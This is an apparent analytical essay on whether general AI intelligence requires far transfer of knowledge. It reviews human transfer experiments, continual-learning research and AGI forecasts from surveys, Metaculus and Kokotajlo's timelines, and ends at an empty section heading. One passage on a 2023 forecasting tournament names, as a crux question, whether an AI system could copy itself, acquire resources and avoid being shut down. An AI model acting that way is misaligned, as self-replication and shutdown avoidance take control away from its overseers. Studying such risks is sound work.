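Freelance design work comes closer to being a field that developers have neglected. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, 3D modeling, video and audio, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

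A model that can prove famous theorems but fails at five out of six freelance projects lacks the general ability people expect of a capable professional. The low success rate fits the view that models are skilled mainly at what they were trained to do. The sixfold rise in that rate is harder to interpret. Few developers advertise their models' skill at architectural drawing, so some of the improvement may have come from training on other things, as we would expect in the deep world. But the newer agents also used a better harness, and developers may have quietly bought data from architects and video editors too.

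## Must a general intelligence transfer knowledge as people do?

A model could in principle match the breadth of human ability by learning thousands of skills separately. It still wouldn't be generally intelligent according to the first premise of the transfer argument, which is that general intelligence requires far transfer. Supporters of this premise usually point to people as evidence, but more than a century of experiments has found surprisingly little far transfer in people.

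### How well do people transfer?

Around 1900, many educators believed that demanding subjects such as Latin trained the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this with simple tasks. In one, people practiced marking words that contained both e and s, and took tests of similar skills before and after. In another, they practiced estimating the areas of rectangles and then judged other shapes. Their improvement carried over only partly, and for some people not at all. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice helps with another task only where the tasks share identical elements. For example, someone who discovers that they usually guess too low can correct for it with triangles as well as rectangles. But the experiments measured only how well people did the second task, not whether they could learn it faster.

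In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a harder problem. A doctor must destroy a stomach tumor with rays. A strong ray would also kill the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak one would leave the tumor unharmed. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Before seeing this problem, students memorized three stories. In one, a general can't send his whole army down a mined road to a fortress, so he sends small groups down many roads to attack together.

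Of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution. Three of the 15 without this hint found it, as did fewer than 10% of people who had not read the story. Students with and without the hint remembered the story equally well, so most of those without it had the knowledge they needed but didn't notice that it applied. In a later experiment without the two irrelevant stories, 43% found the solution before the hint and 76% after it. The groups were small, but Pedone et al. (2001) describe the same pattern across this line of research.

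Experiments on AI should also separate noticing that knowledge is relevant from applying it. When engineers reworded a robot's instructions, its success with an air fryer rose from 5% to 95%. The new wording may have acted like Gick and Holyoak's hint. A fair comparison would give a hint to both the model and the person, or to neither.

Later researchers asked whether practice in one activity makes people better thinkers in general. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined studies of children who learned chess or music or trained their working memory, the ability to hold and use information briefly. Some studies compared these children with children who did no new activity, and others with children who did a different new activity. The second comparison is better because any new activity can raise children's enthusiasm and expectations. The table shows the average gain in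 other skills, measured in standard deviations.

| Training | Compared with no new activity | Compared with another new activity |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

A standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ scale, so the apparent benefit of music falls from nearly four points to less than half a point. Only one chess study used the better comparison, and it found a gain of 0.10 standard deviations. Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on cognitive tests, but Sala and Gobet think this is mainly because more able people take up chess. Near transfer was much stronger, with working memory training improving performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations.

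School lasts longer than most training programs and covers more subjects, and the evidence that it improves intelligence is more encouraging. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* cites a meta-analysis that estimated a gain of about five IQ points from starting school a year earlier and two from an extra year of basic education. The paper casts doubt on the reported gain of one point from a year of higher education. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) found that schooling improved working memory and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems among 6,567 children.

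School may improve a collection of separate skills rather than general intelligence. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11, and gave them ten tests at about 70. In the model that best fitted the results, extra schooling directly improved scores on seven of the tests but did not raise the general factor common to all ten.

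### Why do people still learn new jobs quickly?

Most of these experiments test people once, without help. Bransford and Schwartz, in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), call this "sequestered problem solving" and argue that it misses much of the benefit of earlier learning. Employers want new staff who can learn the job using manuals, colleagues and feedback, and don't expect them to know everything on the first day.

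Suppose a nurse and a school leaver both start work assessing insurance claims. On the first morning neither can assess a claim, so a test given then would show no transfer from nursing. After ten days of training, the nurse gets 70% of claims right and the school leaver 40%. If the two are otherwise alike, T(0) = 0 but T(10) = 30 points, in the notation used earlier. Thorndike's and Gick's experiments measured something close to T(0), while an employer cares more about T(10).

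Bransford and Schwartz describe an experiment in which ten-year-olds and college students planned how to save bald eagles from extinction. Neither group produced a workable plan. But when the researchers asked what they would want to find out, the children mostly wondered about individual eagles, such as how big they are, while the students asked about ecosystems, predators and the specialists they would need. The students' general education had apparently prepared them to learn about eagles. But the experiment did not measure how fast either group learned, and the students were also much older.

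People may learn jobs quickly because most jobs are not very new to them. The nurse in the example already reads medical reports, uses office software and deals with anxious people. An adult has had 20 years of varied practice, so what looks like one case of far transfer may be dozens of cases of near transfer. If so, people resemble a pretrained model more than skeptics usually acknowledge. People may also have a better method of learning, as Ilya Sutskever believes.

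In experiments, people rarely use knowledge from one domain to solve a problem in a distant one unless prompted. If far transfer means doing this unprompted, the human evidence gives little support to the first premise. It better supports a revised premise, that general intelligence requires the ability to learn new work from little experience.

### Is human intelligence general at all?

Yann LeCun denies that people have general intelligence. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that human generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, where computers easily beat people because people can't remember and search enough positions. Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that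 any finite system has to specialize to some extent. But he argued that the brain and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, answered in their February 2026 paper that people, with limited time and memory, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, 30 black or white squares can form 2³⁰ pictures, or about a billion, and there are about 2 to the power of a billion possible rules for answering yes or no to each picture. Almost none of these rules has a pattern, so learning a typical one would mean memorizing about a billion separate answers.

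LeCun's side is right about this, but it proves little about intelligence, because nobody needs to learn patternless rules. It is more useful to ask how people do on problems that have some structure. Hassabis's point about chess and aircraft is strong there, since human evolution did not select for aeronautical engineering. Still, the 747 depended on thousands of specialists and centuries of written knowledge, so it is better evidence that human culture is general than that any one brain is.

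Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is weaker. With enough time and memory, a laptop could also compute anything computable, and it isn't intelligent. The phrase "enough data" also leaves open how much experience a learner needs, which is what skeptics most want to know. Hassabis evidently wants more than generality in theory. A month after saying that AI models have it, he said at Davos that today's systems are "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported.

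LeCun and Hassabis disagree more about the word "general" than about adaptation. In 2026 LeCun argued that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. That is close to the ability Hassabis admires in the inventors of chess.

### Adaptability instead of generality

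Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would qualify if it could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The researchers prefer to measure how fast a system learns because a list of everything it can already do would never be complete.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best systems to specialize, with one AI for folding proteins and another for folding laundry. Part of their case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm beats every other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. But that average includes patternless problems that nobody wants to solve, so the theorem doesn't show that a broad learner must do worse on useful ones. Their stronger argument is about resources. If training on laundry uses up capacity that a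 model needs for proteins, a specialist with the same resources should do better at proteins. However, training on one task can also improve performance on another when the two share structure, as when training on mathematics improved models' scores in science. A broad model can also use a protein specialist as a tool.

A system that adapts quickly to new tasks still needs to transfer knowledge, even if we don't call it "general". Goldfeder and colleagues suggest that it could draw on a world model and generic knowledge learned from unlabeled data. Both would be useful because the same knowledge applies to many tasks. Their proposal doesn't define which tasks are useful or how to measure speed. Speed could mean the number of examples, hours of computation or money a system needs, and these measures may rank systems differently.

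### Could developers simply train for everything?

A developer relying on training coverage would list the tasks people will pay for, build practice material for each and train one model on all of it. People do something similar. Sala and Gobet conclude that the most effective way to acquire a skill is to train that skill, and they recommend that schools focus on specific subjects more than on general problem-solving.

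Whether it is affordable to train a system separately on every task depends on how many tasks there are and how fast they change. As an invented example, suppose the economy contains 50,000 kinds of task and it costs $100,000 to build training for each. Covering them all would cost $5 billion. If a fifth of the tasks change enough each year to need new training, upkeep would cost another $1 billion a year. If each update takes three months, then 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500 tasks, or 5% of the total, would have outdated training at any time. Near transfer would lower the cost because training on one task would partly cover similar tasks.

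*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025, argues that the list of skills can never be finished, because many skills, such as psychotherapy, closed-door negotiations and the use of obscure factory tools, have few recordings to learn from, and almost every occupation keeps changing. The post's main example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, about 2,600 times less. Some leading players also suspected that AlphaStar's results leveled off because the same few opponents played it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses, while its own skills stayed fixed.

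The comparison is fair for AlphaStar but not for today's models. AlphaStar started from recordings of human games, with no other information about the world, whereas GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games after broad pretraining and needed fewer moves than the median person on nearly every level. Those games are far simpler than StarCraft, but on at least some new tasks models no longer need vastly more practice than people. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have since refuted the post's further claim that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any field.

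Its argument about change has held up better, though models can handle change without new weights. If a tax law changes after training, a model can read the new law in its prompt. It can also look up current prices with a search tool, check a calculation by running a program, and keep written notes on how a particular company works. Developers also replace their models often. ARC Prize tested three successive OpenAI models between July and November 2026, so the skills in a leading model may be only months old.

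These methods work best for knowledge that someone can put into words. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Richard Sutton, gave an example of practice that no written note could replace. Some people lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

Notes also accumulate. If a job produces 20,000 words of relevant experience a day, a model that can read a million words at once will run out of room after 50 working days. It then has to choose which notes to open, and a search for "tumor" would not find a note about a fortress. Gick and Holyoak's students had the same difficulty when they remembered the right story but didn't think of using it.

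### Learning that changes the weights

Continual learning would avoid some of these limits by putting new experience into the model's weights. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys old skills that depend on the same weights.

A network with two inputs and two weights is enough to show it. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and after each example

change in each weight = learning rate × error × input

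Suppose the network's two weights start at 1 and 0. For an old task with inputs 1 and 0, the network correctly outputs 1. For a new task with inputs 1 and 1, it should output 3 but outputs 1, an error of 2.

| | Weights | New task (should be 3) | Old task (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both learning rates 0.5 | 2, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Learning rates 0 and 1 | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 |

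When both weights have the same learning rate, the network learns the new task and forgets the old one. If the first weight stays fixed and only the second is trained, the network can do both tasks. In a real network with billions of weights, nobody knows in advance which ones to protect.

In Sutton's design, each weight would have its own learning rate, which the network would also learn. The network would raise or lower each rate according to how well earlier changes worked on the data that arrived next. Most rates would end up tiny, so a new example would greatly change only a few weights.

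His second proposal addresses a different problem. Networks trained for a long time can lose the ability to learn anything new. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which a network learned a long series of image-sorting tasks, each with two new kinds of object. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Their method, continual backpropagation, largely prevented the decline by repeatedly replacing a few little-used units with new random ones. It keeps a network able to learn but doesn't by itself preserve what the network already knows, so Sutton needs both methods.

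*The Oak Architecture* adds a way to build abstract knowledge. An agent picks a feature of its experience, such as a door being open, and makes it a goal. It learns how to achieve the goal, learns to predict the results, and uses those predictions to plan. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that no existing system learns a model and then plans with it. That claim is too strong, since Google DeepMind's MuZero did so for board games and Atari games in 2020. Javed narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions that the system discovers for itself.

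Sutton also calls artificial training data "a big mistake", because he believes that the world is too large to teach in advance and that a program that generates data is always simpler than the world. His interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulators. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators whenever they failed to match real roads, and that an agent should make those corrections itself. Javed fairly describes the human labor needed to make training cover real situations, but he doesn't show that this labor costs too much.

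Neither man gave measurements for a large model. Javed said that developers couldn't apply the new algorithms to an existing language model and would have to train one from scratch, so a full-scale test would be expensive. Machine Heart's *Sutton's New Intentional Updates* (2026) describes a smaller step, a new rule for setting learning rates when an agent learns from one experience at a time. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning tends to collapse when it learns this way.

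Companies already use more limited forms of continual learning. Javed cited the coding tool Cursor, which has updated the weights of its Tab and Composer models with data from many users. Pooling the data reduces forgetting, but no single user can teach the model something specific. Engram, a start-up described in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put one team's knowledge into a model's weights. For now, the strongest published results on learning new tasks after training, such as those on ARC-AGI-3, come from models with fixed weights that keep good records.

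### Which definitions require far transfer?

The first premise is true under some definitions of AGI and false under others.

| Definition of AGI | Is far transfer necessary? |
|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No, if training can cover most of that work |
| Matches a well-educated adult's range of cognitive abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Only for the part that tests reasoning about new problems |
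| Can do almost any cognitive task a person can (Hassabis) | Probably, because people can take on tasks nobody has prepared for |
| Acquires any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize, following Chollet) | Very nearly |

A general intelligence would very nearly have to transfer knowledge between domains. The possible exception is a system with such a good method of learning that it might master each new domain quickly without using anything it had learned in the others. No known learner works this way. People, for example, bring years of experience to every new job.

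A system that met OpenAI's definition through coverage alone would still differ in practice from one that adapts. In the invented example above, 5% of tasks were always waiting for new training. The system could still do most valuable work, but the 5% would include the newest tasks, such as treating patients in the first weeks of an epidemic or running a machine that only one factory owns. For common work the delay would hardly matter, because developers would have a good reason to update the training quickly. But the factory might wait years for a developer to decide its machine was worth the cost, or keep employing a person who can learn to run it in a week.

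## How do forecasters turn the disagreement into probabilities?

Before paying anyone to learn the machine, the owner of that factory might ask how likely AGI is in the next ten years. A forecaster can use an opinion about far transfer to work out an answer, though the opinion alone doesn't provide one.

### From an argument to a number

Consider two possibilities. Either current methods leave a lasting gap in far transfer, however far developers scale them up, or they don't. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 10% if the gap is lasting and 60% if it isn't. The first figure is above zero because someone might invent a better method, or training coverage might turn out to be enough. The second is below 100% because high costs, unreliable systems or regulation could still delay AGI. The overall forecast is

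P(AGI) = P(gap) × 10% + P(no gap) × 60%

A forecaster who gives a lasting gap a 50% chance gets 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%. These numbers and those in the next table are invented.

Now a test result comes out that is three times as likely if there is no lasting gap as if there is one. The forecaster applies Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, and divides the odds of a gap by three. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 3, so the probability of a gap falls from 50% to 25%, and the forecast rises to 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 60% = 47.5%.

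| Forecaster | Belief in the gap, before | Forecast, before | Belief in the gap, after | Forecast, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 35% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Skeptic | 90% | 15% | 75% | 22.5% |
| Optimist | 10% | 55% | 4% | 58% |
| Skeptic who denies that the test measures transfer | 90% | 15% | 90% | 15% |

The first three people agree about what the result means, but the skeptic and the optimist are still about 36 points apart, down from 40. A second, equally strong, independent result would lower the skeptic's belief in the gap to 50% and raise the forecast to 35%. Another high score by the same model on similar games would not be independent, so it should count for much less.

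The skeptic in the last row thinks the result was equally likely whether or not the gap is lasting. For example, someone who believes that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on thousands of similar games would expect it to do well on ARC-AGI-3 in either case. This view is consistent only if the skeptic would also have given no weight to a low score. A skeptic who cited the scores below 1% in March as evidence of a gap can't now say that the games never measured transfer, but could argue that developers started training for the test after March.

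Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change their probability substantially. Transfer is a crux for the people in the table, because their forecast is 50 points higher without a lasting gap than with one. Someone who thinks training coverage is nearly sufficient might forecast 50% with a lasting gap and 60% without one. If this person is undecided about the gap, the test result raises their forecast only from 55% to 57.5%. Two people can therefore argue about transfer even though it hardly affects one person's forecast.

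The 10% and the 60% are conditional forecasts, which are hard to check because only one of the possible conditions ever comes true. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of asking how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. He reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but he lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

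### What do AI researchers say about scaling?

Skeptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about a fifth were students, two-thirds worked mainly in academia, and 19% worked mainly in corporate research. According to the report, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

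That wording includes no date and leaves unclear whether "current AI approaches" means only larger pretraining runs or also includes reinforcement learning, long reasoning and better harnesses. Respondents also didn't have to give a reason, so the 76% may include people who worry about reliability or energy and have no view on transfer.

Respondents could also choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have had stronger opinions than those who skipped the questions.

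Many respondents seem to have thought that symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit rules, were missing. Almost 62% of those who answered the question on reasoning estimated that these techniques would have to supply at least half of what human-level reasoning needs. It isn't clear how they would classify a neural network that writes symbolic rules for itself, as Astra did in the games. AAAI published the report in March 2025, before those games and the mathematical proofs of 2026.

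Doubting that scaling is enough is compatible with expecting AGI soon. Suppose a researcher gives scaling alone a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2035, and thinks that if it fails there is a 30% chance of someone finding the missing method in time. The overall chance is

20% + 80% × 30% = 44%

This researcher would have answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey. Ilya Sutskever's estimate of 5 to 20 years reflects a view of this kind.

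PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* describes a larger survey that did ask for dates, with responses from 2,778 authors who had presented work at leading AI conferences. A journal published the results in October 2025, but the researchers had collected the answers two years earlier. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the researchers asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The change of wording moved the answer by 69 years, which suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

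### What does the expert panel forecast?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more careful series of surveys called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its experts include computer scientists, AI industry professionals, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

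The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The question was whether more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

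The median expert put this at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' even chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

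Fixing the definition's standard at 2025 performance makes it easier to meet through training coverage, since developers don't have to keep up as jobs change. But the word "every" favors skeptics, because it includes small occupations that few developers would build training tasks for. The verdict also depends on the panel's members, some of whom might not recognize a system as AGI even if it met the written standard.

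Forecasts of what a panel will say are easy to mistake for forecasts of what will happen. In an earlier survey, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. It reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Readers pointed out the error in the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected the post and the full report.

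The full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that about half of the variation in the experts' combined forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if skeptics and optimists came to agree, a wide range of possible dates would remain.

### Do forecasters change their minds?

The panel's views have changed slowly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked its members to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised their rating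 by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

These people had nine months of news but did not have to argue with each other. From June to October 2022, the institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters debated, mainly about risks to humanity. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. After months of discussion, the median AI expert still put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

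The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about that risk. The worried group's final estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptical group's was 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other. The participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers could narrow the disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to reduce the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

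Generalization was not among the study's leading short-term cruxes, although a system that could survive on its own would probably have to handle many unfamiliar situations. Also, people who disagree about extinction may agree about when AGI will arrive but differ over whether it would be dangerous. The study therefore doesn't show that an argument about transfer would be as fruitless as one about extinction.

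The expert panel came closer to the question in 2026, when it considered which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The institute's summary doesn't give the answers, so readers can't tell from it how many experts regard poor generalization as the main obstacle. The forecasts alone don't reveal this, because people can give similar numbers for different reasons. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, from an earlier wave of the panel, found deep disagreements of this kind. Two people who both say 20% by 2039 might react in opposite ways to a new result on transfer.

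### How do public questions define AGI?

Many published AGI dates come from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. Its main AGI question is Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on a broad set of exam questions and on programming problems.

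The exams and programming problems favor optimists, because developers can train for them directly. The conversation is a better test of transfer, since a judge can bring up any topic. The model car task pushes the forecast date back, but that may have more to do with manual dexterity than with general intelligence, and a company could also train a robot on similar kits.

Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a play-money prediction market on the skeptics' worry that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might still meet the Metaculus question's criteria. The market gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not consider the system that met the criteria a real AGI, but only seven traders had taken part.

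One Metaculus question is easier than Barnett's overall but stricter about practice. Anthony (2020), a user of the site, posted it seven months earlier, asking about a "weakly general" system. Among other things, the system must explore a difficult Atari game with less than 100 hours of play, and pass a mathematics exam after training on fewer than ten examples of that exam. Those limits are close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. But a model's web training data probably includes far more than ten such exams, so an impressive system could fail to qualify for that reason alone.

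*Forecasting AGI*, a post comparing the two sites, points out that a different set of Manifold markets uses a definition that includes the ability to learn quickly and from experience. That wording suits skeptics, but the markets' creator has to judge whether a system that has fixed weights but keeps good notes learns from experience. Other forecasters would avoid the word AGI. A contributor to the discussion of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* suggested predicting when world energy use will first exceed 130% of its level in every earlier year. Nobody would have to judge whether a machine was intelligent, but energy use could lag years behind what AI can do.

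In mid-October 2025, the median forecast for Barnett's question was October 2033. By the end of that month it was June 2033, with the middle half of the forecast running from October 2028 to June 2045. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki, which stores copies of such pages, recorded a median of September 2032. Manifold's copy of the question gives an expected year of about 2036, but that is an average, which a few very late forecasts can raise well above the median.

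Public figures' forecasts span a still wider range. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, a 2026 forum post, lists forecasts of AGI at the end of 2026 from Elon Musk, a chance of about 50% by 2030 from Demis Hassabis, and around a decade away from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The forecasting group Samotsvety puts the chance at about 28% by 2030. The post also gives 2040 as the median from the survey of 2,778 researchers, but the survey's figure was 2047.

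### Two forecasts far apart

A writer on an online forum argued in October 2025 that the chance of AGI by 2032 was below 0.1%, defining AGI as a system that can think, plan and learn as people do, from no more data than they need. The writer claimed that language models mostly memorize and fill in small gaps between their examples, while paid workers write new training examples wherever the models fail. The writer also claimed that more scaling won't change this, and that seven years is too short for a new method to go from invention to AGI.

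At the other end, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

His forecast relies heavily on METR's time horizons. He cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. A simplified calculation shows how much these two choices matter, using the April 2026 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours and a working year of about 2,000 hours.

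| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years of work, doubling every 5.5 months | 12.0 | 66 months | Autumn 2031 |
| One year of work, doubling every four months | 10.4 | 42 months | Autumn 2029 |

Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier, partly because his model allows the trend to speed up. But even with a steady trend, the date shifts by two years when he changes two inputs, and nobody has measured how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

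Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, saying it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies and extend that trend. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the improvement is 0.5. Two doublings would raise it to 2, making them three times as fast. In August this method and another based on revenue gave slightly earlier dates than before.

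The two sides disagree mainly about the third premise, that more training of the current kind will not produce far transfer. Kokotajlo and colleagues extend trends produced by current methods, which makes sense only if those methods keep adding the abilities that matter. The forum writer expects the methods to stop short of far transfer. None of the trends measures transfer directly, so a skeptic can accept all the data and still doubt that the trends will continue.

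Their milestones also differ. An automated coder could succeed through heavy training in one field, so in principle both forecasts could come true. But Kokotajlo's group expects automated coders to speed up AI research itself, which might lead to whatever method is missing. Other forum users replied to the skeptical writer that AI could do most human work despite learning less efficiently, because it is much faster and cheaper.

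A forecast below 0.1% requires extraordinary confidence. Even if AGI were impossible with a lasting gap, and only 30% likely by 2032 without one, the writer could allow at most one chance in 300 that there is no such gap. The writer also claimed at least 95% confidence in the number. Suppose that in the other 5% of cases the right probability would be 10%. The combined forecast is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

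which is six times the original figure.

Another forum user, who also doubted that language models would lead to AGI, objected to the claim about new methods. In 2018 the approach behind today's language models amounted to little more than a paper or two, and seven years later it could pass almost any written exam. A new method might develop even faster, since researchers now have far more computing power. The writer answered that those seven years had not produced AGI, so the example showed only rapid progress. That is a fair reason to doubt that a new method would produce AGI by 2032, but it can't justify odds of a thousand to one. The writer's evidence has also aged, since part of it was that no language model had made a new scientific discovery.

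Most of the latest figures predate the strongest results of autumn 2026:

| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum skeptic | October 2025 | An AI learns as efficiently as people | Under 0.1% by 2032 |
| Metaculus | March 2026 | Conversation test, model car, exams, programming | Median September 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | A company values AI coders above all its human ones | Median mid-2028 |
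| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Beats strong professionals at nearly all desk work | About 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 |

### Should a reader defer to experts or average the forecasts?

Someone who can't judge the arguments might reasonably defer to people who can, but has to choose among several groups. Academic researchers may know the theory best. Company researchers see unreleased models but have a financial interest in optimism. Superforecasters are good at handling probabilities but may know less about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts underestimated progress less than superforecasters did over the previous 18 months, which is some reason to give the experts more weight.

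Crowd forecasts have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which events happened roughly as often as the crowds predicted. But the crowds were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The questions also ran from hours to years, while some AGI forecasts reach decades ahead, and AGI would be a single event without close precedents.

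The result can also depend heavily on how the forecasts are averaged. If one person says 0.1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is about 25%. Many forecasters instead average the odds, by multiplying them together and taking the square root. Here the odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 1, so the average is about 1 to 32, or 3%. This method gives much more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%, which works well if the extreme forecaster knows something the other doesn't, and badly if that person is overconfident.

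Atkinson used the second method on a collection of AGI forecasts several years ago and got a 28% chance of AGI by 2030 and 59% by 2050. Any such average mixes different definitions of AGI. The forecasters may also have read each other's work, in which case ten similar numbers contain much less information than ten independent ones.

A base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, offers a starting point that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of current models. When something has never happened in n years, a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of its happening in the next m years at

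m / (n + m + 1)

AI research began as a named field in 1956, about 70 years ago. Counting from then, the rule gives a chance of 9 / 80, or about 11%, for the nine years from 2027 to 2035. If a forecaster instead starts counting in 2012, when deep learning took off, there are only 14 years of failure, and the chance is 9 / 24, or about 38%.

A forecaster who counts from 1956 assumes that deep learning is one more method in a long line that fell short. One who counts from 2012 treats it as a new kind of attempt, so earlier failures are weak evidence about its prospects. Forecasters therefore have to take a position on the third premise before they can choose between 11% and 38%.

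## How have the skeptics' and optimists' forecasts fared?

A forecaster who can't choose between those starting points can also check which side's earlier predictions came true. Many predictions can't be scored because they lack a date or an outcome that both sides would recognize. For example, "Neural networks will never really understand" has no date and no agreed test, so no event could count against it.

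### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

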